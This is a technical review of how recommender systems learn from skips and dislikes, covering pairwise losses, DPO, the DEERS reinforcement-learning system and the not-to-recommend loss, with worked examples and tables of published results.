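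Kim and colleagues also counted three-star ratings and unclicked videos as dislikes, which must have made likes and dislikes harder to separate. But the models had learned more than their rankings showed. On Amazon's CD ratings, one model ordered 53% of pairs correctly with its own scores, while a simple classifier using the same user and item vectors reached 70%. Kim and colleagues attribute this gap to the usual way of scoring, which reduces the two vectors to a single product. Better results seem possible, since *Loss Aversion in Recommender Systems* (2018) modelled dislikes explicitly and, on two datasets, improved accuracy while putting fewer disliked items near the top.

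### Correcting for items without a label

When a log has no usable rejections, engineers still have to draw j from the unobserved items, some of which the user would like. Two methods try to correct for this.

Liu, Luo and Wang (2023), in *Debiased Pairwise Learning from Positive-Unlabeled Implicit Feedback*, start from the proportion of unobserved items that the user would like, τ. The average probability that the model ranks a clicked item above a random unobserved one, P(unobserved), mixes comparisons with unwanted items and comparisons with wanted ones:

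P(unobserved) = (1 − τ) · P(unwanted) + τ · P(wanted)

Training should maximise P(unwanted), which nobody can measure directly. But P(wanted) is easy to estimate by comparing the clicked item with other items that the user clicked. Rearranging gives

P(unwanted) = [P(unobserved) − τ · P(wanted)] / (1 − τ)

and the debiased pairwise loss is the negative logarithm of this estimate. Suppose τ is 10%, the model ranks the clicked item above unobserved ones with an average probability of 0.80, and it ranks it above other clicked items with a probability of 0.50. The corrected probability is (0.80 − 0.05)/0.9, or 0.83. The model was doing better than it seemed, because a tenth of the comparisons had no right answer.

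The method needs only a few extra items per training example, but someone has to guess τ. Probabilities estimated from so few items can also exceed 1. With 0.95 and 0.30 in place of 0.80 and 0.50, the corrected probability is 1.02.

Unbiased pairwise learning, from Ren, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Unbiased Pairwise Learning from Implicit Feedback for Recommender Systems*, corrects for which items the user is likely to have seen. It assumes that a click requires two things, that the system showed the item (with probability θ) and that the item was relevant to the user (with probability γ). A pair of clicked item i and unclicked item j then gets the weight

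(1 − γⱼ) / [θᵢ(1 − θⱼγⱼ)]

Dividing by θᵢ gives more weight to clicks on items the system rarely shows. The rest of the formula reduces the weight of j when the user may have ignored it only because they never saw it. In the table, θᵢ is 0.5.

| Chance that the system showed j | Chance that j is relevant | Weight of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.63 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.43 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.43 |
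| 1 | 0.8 | 2.00 |

The formula gives an unclicked item that looks relevant little weight as a negative example if the user probably never saw it, and more than three times as much if they probably did. When the system certainly showed the item, as with a recorded skip, the formula gives it full weight. This treats the missing click as proof that the item was irrelevant, which a skip doesn't establish.

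On a dataset of song ratings, this method scored about 7% higher than ordinary BPR on a measure that gives most weight to the top of the list. Ren and colleagues also replaced a BPR model with it in the retrieval stage of a Tencent content app. Over seven days, time spent in the app rose by 0.7%, and little-seen items were shown more and the most popular ones less. Neither result shows whether users were more satisfied. The method also depends on estimates of θ, from each item's popularity, and γ, from another model, and errors in either can bias it.

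### Preference losses for language models

Some newer recommenders are language models that generate a recommendation as a title or a code. Developers often train them with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method created to teach chatbots from people's choices between two answers. The DPO loss has the same form as the BPR loss but uses a different score.

Li and colleagues, who worked on Kuaishou's satisfaction surveys, set out the derivation for recommenders. Suppose each item x has a reward r(x), which measures how much the user values it. Developers want a model π that earns a high average reward without moving far from a reference model, π_ref, usually a frozen copy from before this stage of training. The parameter β sets the cost of moving away. The best model has the form

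π(x) = π_ref(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x) = β ln[π(x)/π_ref(x)] + β ln Z

The chance that the user prefers x⁺ to x⁻ is the sigmoid of the difference in reward, as in BPR. Z is the same for both items and cancels, which leaves

loss = −ln σ(β ln[π(x⁺)/π_ref(x⁺)] − β ln[π(x⁻)/π_ref(x⁻)])

An item's score is therefore β times the logarithm of how much more likely the model has become to recommend it. Developers again have to decide where the rejected item comes from, and many still sample it. *Aligning Multimodal Sequential Recommendations via Robust Direct Preference Optimization with Sparse MoE* (2026) warns that the highest-scoring item without an interaction is often one the user would like, and draws at random from several high-scoring items instead. Sampling more rejected items doesn't necessarily help. In *DynamicPO*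 (2026), one method's performance fell steadily as the number of sampled rejected items rose.

A few recent systems use recorded rejections. In *Align³GR*, Ye, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a recommender for Kuaishou's advertising platform in two stages. They first paired liked items with explicitly disliked ones, then with items that people saw but didn't click, which are harder to tell apart from liked ones. The public data they used for tests didn't include feedback from a dislike button, so they had another language model score the sentiment of reviews instead.

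On a dataset of musical instruments, a model trained with randomly sampled negatives ranked the next item in its top ten for 12.95% of users. Training on pairs in which the rejected items were the model's own wrong guesses raised this to 13.96%, and adding the feedback pairs raised it to 14.42%, so feedback accounts for about a third of the gain. In a live test, the whole system raised advertising revenue by 1.432%, but Ye and colleagues do not report whether users disliked fewer of the adverts.

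Li and colleagues paired videos that users called satisfying in a survey with videos they called unsatisfying. Their reference model is a small network that keeps learning from new survey answers, rather than a frozen model. Training changes the main model most on pairs where it separates the two videos less clearly than this network does. In a seven-day test in two parts of the app, "dissatisfied" answers fell by 0.652% and 1.129%, while watch time rose by about 0.5%. The reductions are small, but this is the only one of these systems with live evidence that users were less dissatisfied. The test covered the whole design, so the preference loss accounts for only part of the improvement.

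*Shape Your Feed* (2026) describes a system that judges whether posts match what a user has asked for. Its training pairs come from explicit feedback, and a panel of language models supplies judgements where feedback is missing. Adding direct preference optimisation (DPO) raised accuracy from 74.9% to 79.4% on feeds that matched the user's preferences, but only from 99.2% to 99.4% on feeds that did not. The model was already very good at spotting mismatches, so training on rejections could improve this only slightly.

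### Order without level

Every loss in this family depends only on differences between scores. A pair of items with scores of 3 and 1 has a loss of 0.13, and so does a pair with scores of −1 and −3. These losses therefore cannot distinguish a user who loved one item and liked the other from a user who disliked one and hated the other.

Pairwise learning's reliance on comparisons matters most when a user wants nothing on offer. Suppose someone skips a football clip, dislikes a prank clip and closes the app. If a skip ranks above a dislike, this session produces one pair, in which the football clip ranks above the prank clip. Training then raises the football clip's score by 0.15, although the user wanted neither. Comparing the rejected clips with never-shown ones would lower the rejected clips' scores, but it could only teach the model that they were worse than something else in the catalogue.

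DPO has the same weakness. Suppose the reference model recommends the cooking clip 2% of the time and the prank clip 4% of the time, and training lowers both to 1%. With β at 0.1, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.659, even though the model is now half as likely to recommend the clip the user liked. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) found that DPO often fails to make preferred answers more likely because the rejected answers dominate the loss. The lost probability can also go to text that doesn't correspond to any item. For this reason, *TransX Technical Report* (2026) suggests combining DPO with an ordinary loss that rewards the model for generating what users chose.

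A recommender can learn the absolute level of its scores if it has a fixed point for comparison. An extra item called "nothing", whose score is always 0, can provide one. Liked items should score above it and disliked items below it, so an item with score y has a loss of −ln σ(y) if it was liked and −ln σ(−y) if it was disliked. This is the standard loss for predicting a yes-or-no label, so a pairwise method with a fixed zero becomes ordinary label prediction.

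Kim and colleagues tried a version of this by training SIGformer with an extra classifier that predicts whether a user liked or disliked an item, then adding its output to the ranking score. Their measure of the results subtracts points for disliked items in the top 20. It rose by 26% on CDs, 46% on music and 187% on Epinions, a product review site. On KuaiRand it went from slightly below zero to slightly above, while the conventional measure, which ignores dislikes, fell by 3.9%. On KuaiRec, no setting improved the new measure without lowering the conventional one by more than 5%.

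Some products can do without the level of the scores. A shop with ten spaces on its front page will fill them whatever the scores are, so it mainly needs the right order. A platform deciding whether to send someone a notification also needs to know whether the best candidate is worth sending, because it could send nothing.

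## What did the best-known pairwise system for negative feedback show?

The best-known attempt to learn from skips through pairwise comparison is DEERS, a recommender for the Chinese online retailer JD.com. Xiangyu Zhao, Liang Zhang and colleagues presented it in 2018 in *Recommendations with Negative Feedback via Pairwise Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their tests suggest that skips help a model predict clicks and orders if the model keeps them separate from positive feedback. The tests do not show whether shoppers were more satisfied. The pairwise part of the loss also has a flaw that the better-known Bayesian Personalized Ranking loss avoids.

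### The value of a recommendation

DEERS uses reinforcement learning, in which a system learns which actions bring the most reward over time. Its main terms are:

- The state (s) is what the system knows about the user at a given moment.
- An action (a) is the recommendation of one item.
- The reward (r) is a number that depends on the user's response. DEERS gives 0 for a skip, 1 for a click and 5 for an order.
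- The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the total reward the system expects if it recommends item a in state s and makes the best available choices afterwards.

A neural network estimates the Q-values, and the system recommends the item with the highest one. After each logged response, training moves the estimate towards a target:

y = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the items the system could recommend next. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.95 and the best next item has a Q-value of 3, the target is 3.85 after a click and 2.85 after a skip.

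DEERS therefore gives a skip a smaller reward than a click, but never a negative one. A reward of zero still has some effect, unlike in REINFORCE, because training lowers an item's Q-value if the network had predicted a click. But the reward is the same whether the shopper hated the item or never noticed it. Anything else the system learns from a skip has to come through the state or the pairwise term.

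The state consists of two lists, the last ten items the user clicked or ordered and the last ten they skipped. Each new item replaces the oldest one on the list that matches the user's response. If the state contained only clicked and ordered items, a skip would leave it unchanged, and nothing would stop the system from recommending something very similar next.

Each list has its own network branch, in which a gated recurrent unit, a small network that processes items in order, summarises the list. The branch then combines that summary with the candidate item, and later layers merge the branches into one Q-value. This design is meant to favour candidates that resemble what the user clicked and differ from what they skipped.

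### The competitor item

The pairwise term compares each item with a "competitor", the closest item in time from the same category that received a different kind of feedback. The paper illustrates this with a session of seven recommendations. The last column below shows the discounted sum of rewards from each step to the end of the session, with γ = 0.95.

| Step | Category | Response | Reward | Competitor | Discounted reward from here on |
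|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Skip | 0 | Item 3 | 5.53 |
| 2 | B | Click | 1 | Item 5 | 5.82 |
| 3 | A | Click | 1 | Item 1 | 5.07 |
| 4 | C | Skip | 0 | Item 7 | 4.29 |
| 5 | B | Skip | 0 | Item 2 | 4.51 |
| 6 | A | Skip | 0 | Item 3 | 4.75 |
| 7 | C | Order | 5 | Item 4 | 5.00 |

Item 3 could compete with item 1 or item 6, because the user skipped both and all three are in category A. The model chooses item 1 because it is two steps away, while item 6 is three. If category A were phones and category B were kettles, the model would compare a clicked phone only with a skipped phone, never with a skipped kettle.

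The two items come from different moments, so their Q-values belong to different states. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues assume that tastes stay fairly stable over a short period, and that the user would have skipped item 5 even if the system had shown it at step 2. That seems reasonable for most pairs, but not if the user skipped the second kettle because they had just found a suitable one.

A session of nothing but skips again produces no pairs, but in DEERS those skips still fill the negative half of the state.

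### A gap without a direction

For an item with a competitor, the loss is

loss = [y − Q(s, a)]² − α[Q(s, a) − Q(sᶜ, aᶜ)]²

where aᶜ is the competitor, sᶜ is the state in which the system recommended it, and α sets the weight of the pairwise term. The first bracket is the ordinary error of the Q-value. The second is the gap between the two items. Because of the minus sign, a wider gap means a lower loss.

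The loss is meant to move the clicked item above the skipped one. But squaring the gap between their scores removes its sign, so the loss falls as much when the skipped item leads by 2 points as when the clicked item does. Bayesian Personalized Ranking keeps the sign and adjusts the scores most strongly when the order is wrong. The next table compares the two losses, assuming α is 0.1 and the two items are each other's competitors, so the pair counts twice.

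| Clicked item's lead | Push on the clicked item from the DEERS term | Push from Bayesian Personalized Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 upwards | 0.12 upwards |
| 0 | None | 0.50 upwards |
| −1 | 0.40 downwards | 0.73 upwards |

The DEERS term has no effect when the model gives both items the same Q-value. It pushes hard when the model already ranks them correctly, and pushes in the wrong direction when the model ranks them incorrectly. The term also has no lower bound, so on its own it would keep driving the two Q-values apart.

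The first term has to supply both the direction and the limit. Items 2 and 5 show how this works if we ignore future rewards, so that the targets are simply 1 for the click and 0 for the skip. If both Q-values can move freely, the total loss for the pair is

(1 − Q₂)² + (0 − Q₅)² − 2α(Q₂ − Q₅)²

and its minimum depends on α.

| Weight α | Clicked item's Q-value | Skipped item's Q-value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
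| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.33 | −0.33 | 1.67 |
| 0.2 | 3 | −2 | 5 |
| 0.25 or more | No minimum | No minimum | Unlimited |

With a small weight, the pairwise term gives the skipped item a value below zero, which the rewards alone would never do, but it also moves both items' values away from the rewards they were meant to predict. At a weight of 0.25, the first term can no longer offset the pairwise term, and the loss falls without limit as the two values move apart.

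The limit can be lower in a longer session. If a user clicks one phone and skips eight, the clicked phone is the competitor of all eight. Nine comparisons, its own and those of the skipped phones, then push on its Q-value, but only one target holds it in place. With these numbers, the loss has no minimum even at a weight of 0.1. DEERS wouldn't necessarily break down, because in a real network all items share parameters and training eventually stops, which also restrains the Q-values, but the weight needs careful tuning.

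In the experiments, results peaked when the pairwise term had a weight of 0.1. The term therefore seems to have helped in small amounts, and the calculation gives one possible reason why larger amounts did not.

For a pair like this, the gap that minimises the loss equals the difference between the two targets divided by 1 − 4α. At a weight of 0.1, the pairwise term therefore multiplies the gap that the first term alone would produce by 1.67, even when that gap favours the skipped item. The gap can favour the skipped item because the targets include future rewards. In the seven-step session, the user skipped item 1 and clicked item 3, but the rewards after the skip totalled 5.53, while the click and the rewards after it totalled 5.07. If the targets matched these totals, the pairwise term would widen the skipped item's lead from 0.46 to 0.76.

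The actual targets would differ, because they depend on the best next recommendation rather than on what the system showed. But the problem would remain, since the correct Q-value for an item early in a promising session can be high even if the user skips it. Comparing both items in the same state would be safer.

A loss that specifies which item should score higher would also help. *Enhancing Sequential Music Recommendation with Negative Feedback-informed Contrastive Learning* (2024) describes one that uses every skipped track in a session as a negative example, instead of one competitor per item, but doesn't require the tracks to be of the same kind. For each next track that the user accepts, the loss falls as the model rates that track a better match than the skipped ones. The model measures the match by cosine similarity, which lies between −1 and 1, so the loss has a lower limit.

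### One million shopping sessions

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues used one million recommendation sessions recorded on JD.com in September 2017, training on 70% and testing on the other 30%. *Reinforcement learning based recommender systems* (2021), a survey of the field, lists the tests as offline and simulated, with MAP and NDCG as the measures of ranking quality. Both are higher when the items a user responded to are nearer the top of the list.

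In the offline test, DEERS reordered only the items each shopper had already seen, because the log has no responses to any others. It ranked the clicked and ordered items higher than the comparison systems did, including a version that used only positive feedback. The paper presents the results as charts, so the exact gains are hard to state.

Reordering is a fair test of whether a model can tell a clicked phone from a skipped one, but a weaker test of whether it can pick a few items from a huge catalogue, as a recommender must. JD.com's existing system had already made that selection and would have left out most products that were obviously unsuitable.

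To test longer interactions, the researchers built a simulator that predicts whether a shopper would skip, click or order an item. Its predictions had a precision of 90% on logs set aside for testing. Skips greatly outnumber clicks, though, so a simulator that always predicted a skip would also be right most of the time. If shoppers would click on 5 of 100 items, and the simulator is right about 90% of clicks and 90% of skips, it would produce an average of 4.5 correct clicks and 9.5 false ones. A recommender could then earn most of its reward from clicks that no real shopper would have made.

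No live shoppers used DEERS in these tests, and nobody asked shoppers whether they were satisfied. The rewards would not have reflected dissatisfaction either, because a shopper who opens a product page, feels misled and leaves still earns the system 1 point, and one who orders the product and returns it earns it 5. DEERS uses negative feedback to predict engagement better, but it is still trained to maximise a weighted count of clicks and orders. Learning from skips could therefore lead it to recommend more items that people click and regret.

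The researchers questioned whether skips show dislike, because users may have preferred another item or not looked properly. They suggested recording how long people spend on items to find stronger signs of rejection. The competitor item partly solves this problem, because the comparison requires only that the user preferred the clicked phone. The problem remains in the negative half of the state, which treats all ten skipped items as things to avoid.

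### Do skips need a separate branch?

One variant of DEERS, which fed positive and negative feedback into an ordinary network without separate branches, did worse than the version that used positive feedback alone. The researchers' explanation is that skips far outnumber clicks and can obscure them. This may be the paper's most useful result for engineers, because it means that adding negative feedback in the obvious way can be worse than leaving it out.

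Later work adopted the split state more readily than the pairwise term. *A Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Recommender Systems* (2021) describes DEERS's two-part state but omits the comparison between competitors when it gives the objective. The survey also describes a successor, DRCGR, by Gao, Xia and Li (2019), which processes positive feedback with a convolutional network, a type more often used for images. It learns to represent negative feedback through adversarial training, in which two networks improve by being trained against each other. As in DEERS, a network then uses both representations to estimate Q-values. On online shopping data, DRCGR outperformed the systems its designers compared it with.

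In *Benefiting from Negative yet Informative Feedback by Contrasting Opposing Sequential Patterns*, Ivanova, Frolov and Vasilev (2025) dropped reinforcement learning but kept the two branches. One transformer learns to predict the next item a user will like from those they liked before, and another does the same for disliked items. A third part of the loss trains the model to score the next liked item above the ones the user disliked. They tested the model on two sets of film ratings, a set of toy reviews and viewing data from Kion, a film and television service.

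They also scored the models separately on liked and disliked items, which most evaluations don't do. The first figure in each cell below is the percentage of test users whose next liked item appeared in the model's top ten. The second is the same percentage for the next disliked item, calculated from the difference the paper reports between the two rates. A good model has a high first figure and a low second one.

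| Data | Liked items only | Whole history, feedback unmarked | Two branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, 1 million ratings | 15.9 / 8.6 | 16.8 / 18.4 | 17.2 / 9.9 |
| MovieLens, 20 million ratings | 8.7 / 6.0 | 9.0 / 8.6 | 9.3 / 6.5 |
| Amazon toys | 10.0 / 6.4 | 12.8 / 17.0 | 11.1 / 6.9 |
| Kion | 21.4 / 11.1 | 21.8 / 14.6 | 21.6 / 11.2 |

On two of the four datasets, the model that mixed all the feedback together without marking it as positive or negative was more likely to find the item a user disliked than the one they liked. The two-branch model avoided most of these errors, a result Ivanova and colleagues describe as a reduction in wrongly promoted items.

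But compared with a model trained only on liked items, the two-branch model recommended slightly more disliked items on every dataset. It also recommended more liked items, so the extra data helped, but mainly by showing the model what people tend to choose. The definition of dislike may be partly responsible. The threshold for toys was the median rating of five stars, so four-star reviews evidently counted as negative.

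Unlike DEERS, the model from Ivanova and colleagues uses only its positive branch to make recommendations. Negative feedback affects the result through the item vectors, which the two branches share during training. If a user skips three phones in a row, the model's input does not change, whereas DEERS would add all three to its state immediately.

More recent evidence suggests that separate branches may not be necessary. Cheng and colleagues combined clicks and skips into one chronological sequence and added a learned marker to each item to show which kind it was. They kept the sequence length fixed, so skips replaced some older clicks. Across three public datasets and five kinds of model, this improved AUC by 1.9% to 9.6% compared with histories of positive actions alone. AUC measures how reliably a model scores clicked items above unclicked ones.

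A simple marker produced most of the improvement, but it changes every skipped item in the same way, whichever candidate the system is scoring. Cheng and colleagues therefore added a step that compares each past item with the candidate. A skipped phone can then count heavily against another phone and hardly affect a kettle. The reasoning is similar to that behind the competitor item, but the comparison applies during prediction as well as training.

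These results don't directly contradict the DEERS experiment. Cheng and colleagues reserved a preset share of places for positive actions, so skips could not crowd them out, and newer models are also better at picking out individual items from a long history. Cheng and colleagues did not include systems with separate modules for negative feedback in their comparison, so it is still unclear which design works better. Both experiments support the idea that a model has to know which items the user skipped.

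### Did planning ahead help?

One of the most demanding parts of DEERS is its attempt to plan for later rewards. *Towards Validating Long-Term User Feedbacks in Interactive Recommendation Systems* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to an independent test. The paper cites DEERS as the source of one of its models, but that model is a plain Q-network without the two branches or the pairwise term. Its input is a single sequence of films, each with the user's rating. The study therefore tests Q-learning for recommendation rather than replicating DEERS.

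The researchers compared this model with a greedy one, which was the same except that its discount factor was 0, so it recommended the film with the highest predicted rating. Both models made 40 recommendations in a row to simulated users, and the table gives the average rating.

| Data | Planning ahead | Greedy |
|---|---|---|
| EachMovie | 5.079 | 5.116 |
| MovieLens, 1 million ratings | 4.689 | 4.680 |
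| MovieLens, 20 million ratings | 4.483 | 4.536 |
| Netflix | 4.608 | 4.689 |

The greedy model did better on three datasets and almost as well on the fourth. Giving more weight to future rewards tended to make the results worse. To find out why, Lee and colleagues used the simulator itself to search for good sequences of recommendations. Choosing the best film at each step achieved between 98.4% and 99.8% of the reward from a search that kept ten possible sequences open. Planning could improve the reward very little, so trying to predict future rewards mostly added noise.

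Film ratings may be unusual in this respect, because what someone thinks of one film probably has little effect on what they think of the next. A shopper who has just bought a phone, however, may want a case and will not want another phone. Lee and colleagues limit their conclusion to the public datasets, and the JD.com logs could well contain longer-term effects.

Q-learning can also overestimate values when it learns only from logs. Its target uses the highest Q-value among all possible next items, including many that the old system never showed in that situation. If the real values of 1,000 such items are all 3, but the estimates vary between 2 and 4, the maximum will be close to 4. In live use, the system would recommend the overrated item and lower its estimate when the user skipped it. A log can't provide that correction, so the error passes into the targets for earlier items.

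Xiao and Wang (2021), in *A General Offline Reinforcement Learning Framework for Interactive Recommendation*, call this extrapolation error and say it is especially serious for recommenders because they have many items to choose from. In their experiments, ordinary Q-learning generally performed poorly on logged feedback. They propose keeping the new system's choices close to those in the log, where there is evidence about how users respond.

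These findings make a greedy version of DEERS, with a discount factor of 0, an obvious comparison. Its target would always be 1 for a click, 5 for an order and 0 for a skip. Later events in the seven-step session could no longer give item 1 a higher target than item 3. The pairwise term would still not specify which item should score higher, but the first term would always favour the clicked item.

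## How else can negative feedback enter training?

A recommender can also learn from a dislike without comparing the disliked item with one the user liked. Wang and colleagues did this at Google with what they call a "not-to-recommend" loss. Their retrieval model gives every item in the catalogue a probability, and its ordinary loss is −ln p, where p is the probability of an item the user responded to positively. For items with negative feedback, they added another kind of term:

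−ln(1 − p)

This is close to zero when the model is unlikely to recommend the item, and it grows without limit as p approaches 1. Each term has its own weight, so engineers can make a dislike count for more than a skip.

### A push that fades

The gradient of the loss with respect to the disliked item's score is the product of two rates. Under the softmax function, p rises with the score at a rate of p(1 − p), and the loss rises with p at a rate of 1/(1 − p), so the gradient is p.

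Engineers could instead give the ordinary loss a negative weight, which turns −ln p into ln p. The derivative of this loss with respect to p is 1/p, so its gradient with respect to the score is 1 − p.

| Probability of the disliked item | Downward push from the not-to-recommend loss | Downward push from a negatively weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
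| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

The not-to-recommend loss lowers an item's score most when the model is likely to recommend it again, and stops lowering it once that chance is almost zero. The negatively weighted loss has its strongest effect on items the model is already unlikely to recommend. It also has no lower limit, so training can keep lowering their scores forever.

Wang and colleagues reject the negative weight because, they say, the gradient grows without limit as p approaches zero. That is true of the gradient on the probability, 1/p, but the softmax function cancels this factor, so the push on the score never exceeds 1, as the table shows. The problem can still return in the model's parameters. If a score is the product of a user vector and an item vector, the gradient on each vector grows with the length of the other. A push that never fades keeps lengthening both vectors, so each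 step is larger than the last.

Adding the new term to the earlier session, with a weight of 1 and the same step size of 0.3, now separates the disliked clip from the one the user never saw.

| Clip | What happened | Score after training on the click | Score after training on the click and the dislike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | Clicked | +0.20 | +0.25 |
| Prank | Disliked | −0.10 | −0.20 |
| Chess | Never shown | −0.10 | −0.05 |

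If the user had disliked the prank clip and closed the app, the session would still have produced a training example. Wang and colleagues considered adding disliked items to the sampled negatives for nearby clicks, but they could then have trained on a dislike only if there was a click near it.

Because the push fades as an item's probability falls, a dislike can have too little effect in a large catalogue. An item with a probability of 0.001 is a very strong candidate among a million, yet a dislike lowers its score with a push of only 0.001, while a click would raise it with a push of 0.999. The weights therefore matter a great deal. Wang and colleagues suggest setting them according to how strong and how common each signal is, and how large its loss is compared with the loss for positive feedback.

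The effect of a dislike on similar items depends on what else the model would have recommended. In a model that scores items by multiplying user and item vectors, the loss moves the user's vector away from the disliked item and towards the average of all the others, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a user dislikes a cooking clip with a shouting presenter, and that 80% of the other likely recommendations are cooking clips and 10% involve shouting. The weight on shouting then falls 4.5 times as much as the weight on cooking (0.9 against 0.2). For a user who rarely gets cooking clips, the two weights would fall by similar amounts. Training on a well-chosen pair of clips separates the two possible causes of the dislike more reliably, but requires someone to choose the pair.

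### What changed for users

Wang and colleagues then tested the loss on live users of the platform's homepage, comparing a model that ignored dislikes with three that used them in different ways.

| Use of dislikes | Change in dislike rate |
|---|---|
| Delete disliked items from the user's history | −0.84% |
| Input feature only | −0.34% (not significant) |
| Input feature and training label | −2.44% |

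Repeat dislikes of the same creator fell by 9.60%, which is better evidence that the model had learned from earlier dislikes. The overall effect was likely to be small because ranking models and hand-written rules later in the pipeline already dealt with some unwanted items.

In the platform's full-screen feed, the dislike rate fell by 1.10% and repeat dislikes of the same creator fell by 7.10%. A separate satisfaction model estimated that unsatisfying consumption fell by 0.35% and that satisfying consumption did not change. Learning from dislikes seems to have removed some bad recommendations without adding good ones.

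Skips had a broader effect. When Wang and colleagues used them as negative labels in the full-screen feed, the platform's measure of enjoyment rose by 0.40%, and the number of people active for at least an hour a day rose by 0.61%. Repeat skips of the same creator fell by 1.44%, and the feed became slightly more diverse. Because skips are so common, they cover many more of a user's dislikes than the button does, but many skips reflect indifference instead. The fading push may make it less harmful to treat indifference as dislike, since the push has little effect on items that already have a low probability.

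### The response to a single dislike

None of these figures measures responsiveness, which is how much a recommender cuts back on similar items after a user rejects one. Responsiveness is hard to estimate from logs, because people who dislike a clip also differ from other users in what they watch and skip.

Wang and colleagues therefore used the simulation described earlier, in which a user watches an item for a long time and either dislikes it or doesn't. Both versions began with the same 49 recommendations, to which the simulated user responded at random. Over 2,000 simulations, the researchers compared how many of the next recommendations came from the same creator or content cluster as the watched item.

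| Model | Fewer items from the same cluster | Fewer items from the same creator |
|---|---|---|
| No dislike signals | No change | No change |
| Dislikes as an input feature | 22.7% | 22.8% |
| Dislikes as a feature and a label | 60.8% | 64.1% |

If 30 of the next 100 recommendations would have come from the disliked item's cluster, the feature alone would cut that number to about 23, and the feature and label together would cut it to about 12.

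The model in the middle row was trained only to predict what users would engage with next, with no penalty for recommending disliked items, yet it still recommended fewer similar items after a dislike. People who press the dislike button must therefore tend to engage less with similar items afterwards, so a dislike reflects more than a momentary reaction.

A 61% reduction in similar items is compatible with a 2.44% fall in dislikes. Most people rarely press the dislike button, so many dislikes probably come from users who have never disliked anything similar. The simulation also covers only the next set of recommendations from one retrieval model, so it cannot show how long the effect lasts or how a whole platform responds, which outside audits have tried to measure. A larger reduction isn't always better for the user, since someone who disliked a cooking clip because the cook was shouting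 may not want 61% fewer cooking clips.

### Predicting the skip itself

A ranking model can treat a skip as an outcome to predict. Pan, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning and Optimization of Implicit Negative Feedback for Industrial Short-video Recommender System*, describe a model at Kuaishou that predicts three responses to each video:

- The user watches for less than three seconds, which counts as a skip.
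- The user watches for longer than 50% of the video's other viewers.
- The user watches for longer than 60% of the video's other viewers.

Each prediction has its own loss, and training minimises a weighted sum of the three. The predictions share some parts of the network, so the model can use what it learns about watching to predict skipping. The system ranks videos by a separate weighted sum of the predictions, in which skipping has a negative weight.

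This design can represent mixed reactions. A video might have a high chance of both an early skip and a long watch, because some people love it and others leave at once. A model trained with a pairwise loss on a long watch in one session and a skip in another would average the two into a middling score. Comparing each viewer's watch time with that of others who watched the same video also keeps long videos from scoring higher just because they are long.

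The choice of training examples is questionable, however. As Pan and colleagues describe it, the model learns to distinguish skipped videos from randomly chosen videos the user hasn't interacted with. But the recommender selected the skipped videos to suit the user, unlike the random ones, so the model could predict a high chance of a skip for videos that suit the user well. Training it to distinguish skipped videos from watched ones would avoid this.

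In a seven-day test on Kuaishou, adding the component that reads the user's history of watches and skips reduced use of the "reduce similar videos" function by 0.251% and raised the number of active users by 0.055%. The two versions were otherwise the same, so the test measured the benefit of including skips in the history, not the benefit of predicting them.

### Rejections in the user's history

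Cheng and colleagues, whose models take in a single sequence of clicks and skips marked as positive or negative, tested whether the skips caused the improvement. When they kept the same items but assigned the markers at random, the models did much worse than with positive actions alone. When they replaced the skipped items with random ones, the models also did worse on the two datasets with millions of items, but slightly better on KuaiRec, which has about 10,000. Recent skips helped more than old ones.

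The users who gained most from skips also differed between datasets. In the Tencent advertising data, they were users with at most one positive action, presumably because the model otherwise had almost no data on them. On KuaiRec, they were the most active users. These users had far more positive actions than the sequence's 100 places could hold, so adding recent skips displaced only old clicks.

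The KuaiRec result needs some caution because a view counted as positive only if the user watched for at least twice the video's length. Watching a clip once from start to finish therefore counted as "negative" feedback. Some of the improvement must come from giving the model data on what people watched rather than what they rejected.

Adding dislikes as a feature achieved little in the Google test, and the contrast with these gains is probably due to the training labels. Google's retrieval model had only positive labels until Wang and colleagues added negative ones. A click model already trains on skipped items as examples of no click, so it has to predict rejection, and a history of rejections is more useful for that task.

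Ivanova and colleagues, who gave liked and disliked items separate branches, used dislikes to train the negative branch and to compute a contrastive loss. This loss works like a softmax over a catalogue containing only the next liked item and the items this user disliked. With one disliked item, it becomes the Bayesian Personalized Ranking loss, −ln σ(y⁺ − y⁻), where y⁺ and y⁻ are the scores of the liked and disliked items.

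They also trained versions with only one of the two parts. On the smaller MovieLens dataset, predicting dislikes did more to help the model find liked films, while the contrastive loss did more to keep disliked films out of the top ten. But a model that read likes and dislikes in one unmarked sequence still put the next disliked film in its top ten more often than the next liked one, even with a similar contrastive loss added. The rest of its loss still rewarded it for predicting disliked films, which limited the effect of penalising them.

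### Predicting dislikes and filtering them out

*CoNRec*, from the online retailer Alibaba, turns the usual task around and trains a language model to generate the items a user will reject. The system represents each product by a short code based on its title and picture, so that similar products have similar codes. Training then has two main stages. In the first, the model sees one product that a user repeatedly rejected and three that the same user bought, and has to pick out the rejected one. In the second, it generates products from the user's history and earns a reward for each one according to

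reward = similarity to the closest future rejection − γ × similarity to the closest future positive

where γ sets the penalty for suggesting something the user will like. The future rejections are those of the next seven days, together with products that the same people tend to reject.

The researchers had to introduce the user's history gradually, starting with three days of rejections and adding positive actions last. When they gave an existing language-model recommender both kinds of history at once, it found the next rejected item 45% less often than with rejections alone. The more common positive actions masked the rejections, much as skips masked clicks in DEERS.

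Given 20 products that a user had seen on the same day, *CoNRec* identified the rejected one in 69.5% of cases, compared with 34.5% for the best earlier method and 5% for guessing. But when the model had to generate 20 products from the whole catalogue, only 4.4% of its lists included a product the user rejected in the following week. It is therefore much better at recognising a bad recommendation than at naming one in advance. The intended use requires recognition, since the system would drop any candidate that closely resembles a predicted rejection.

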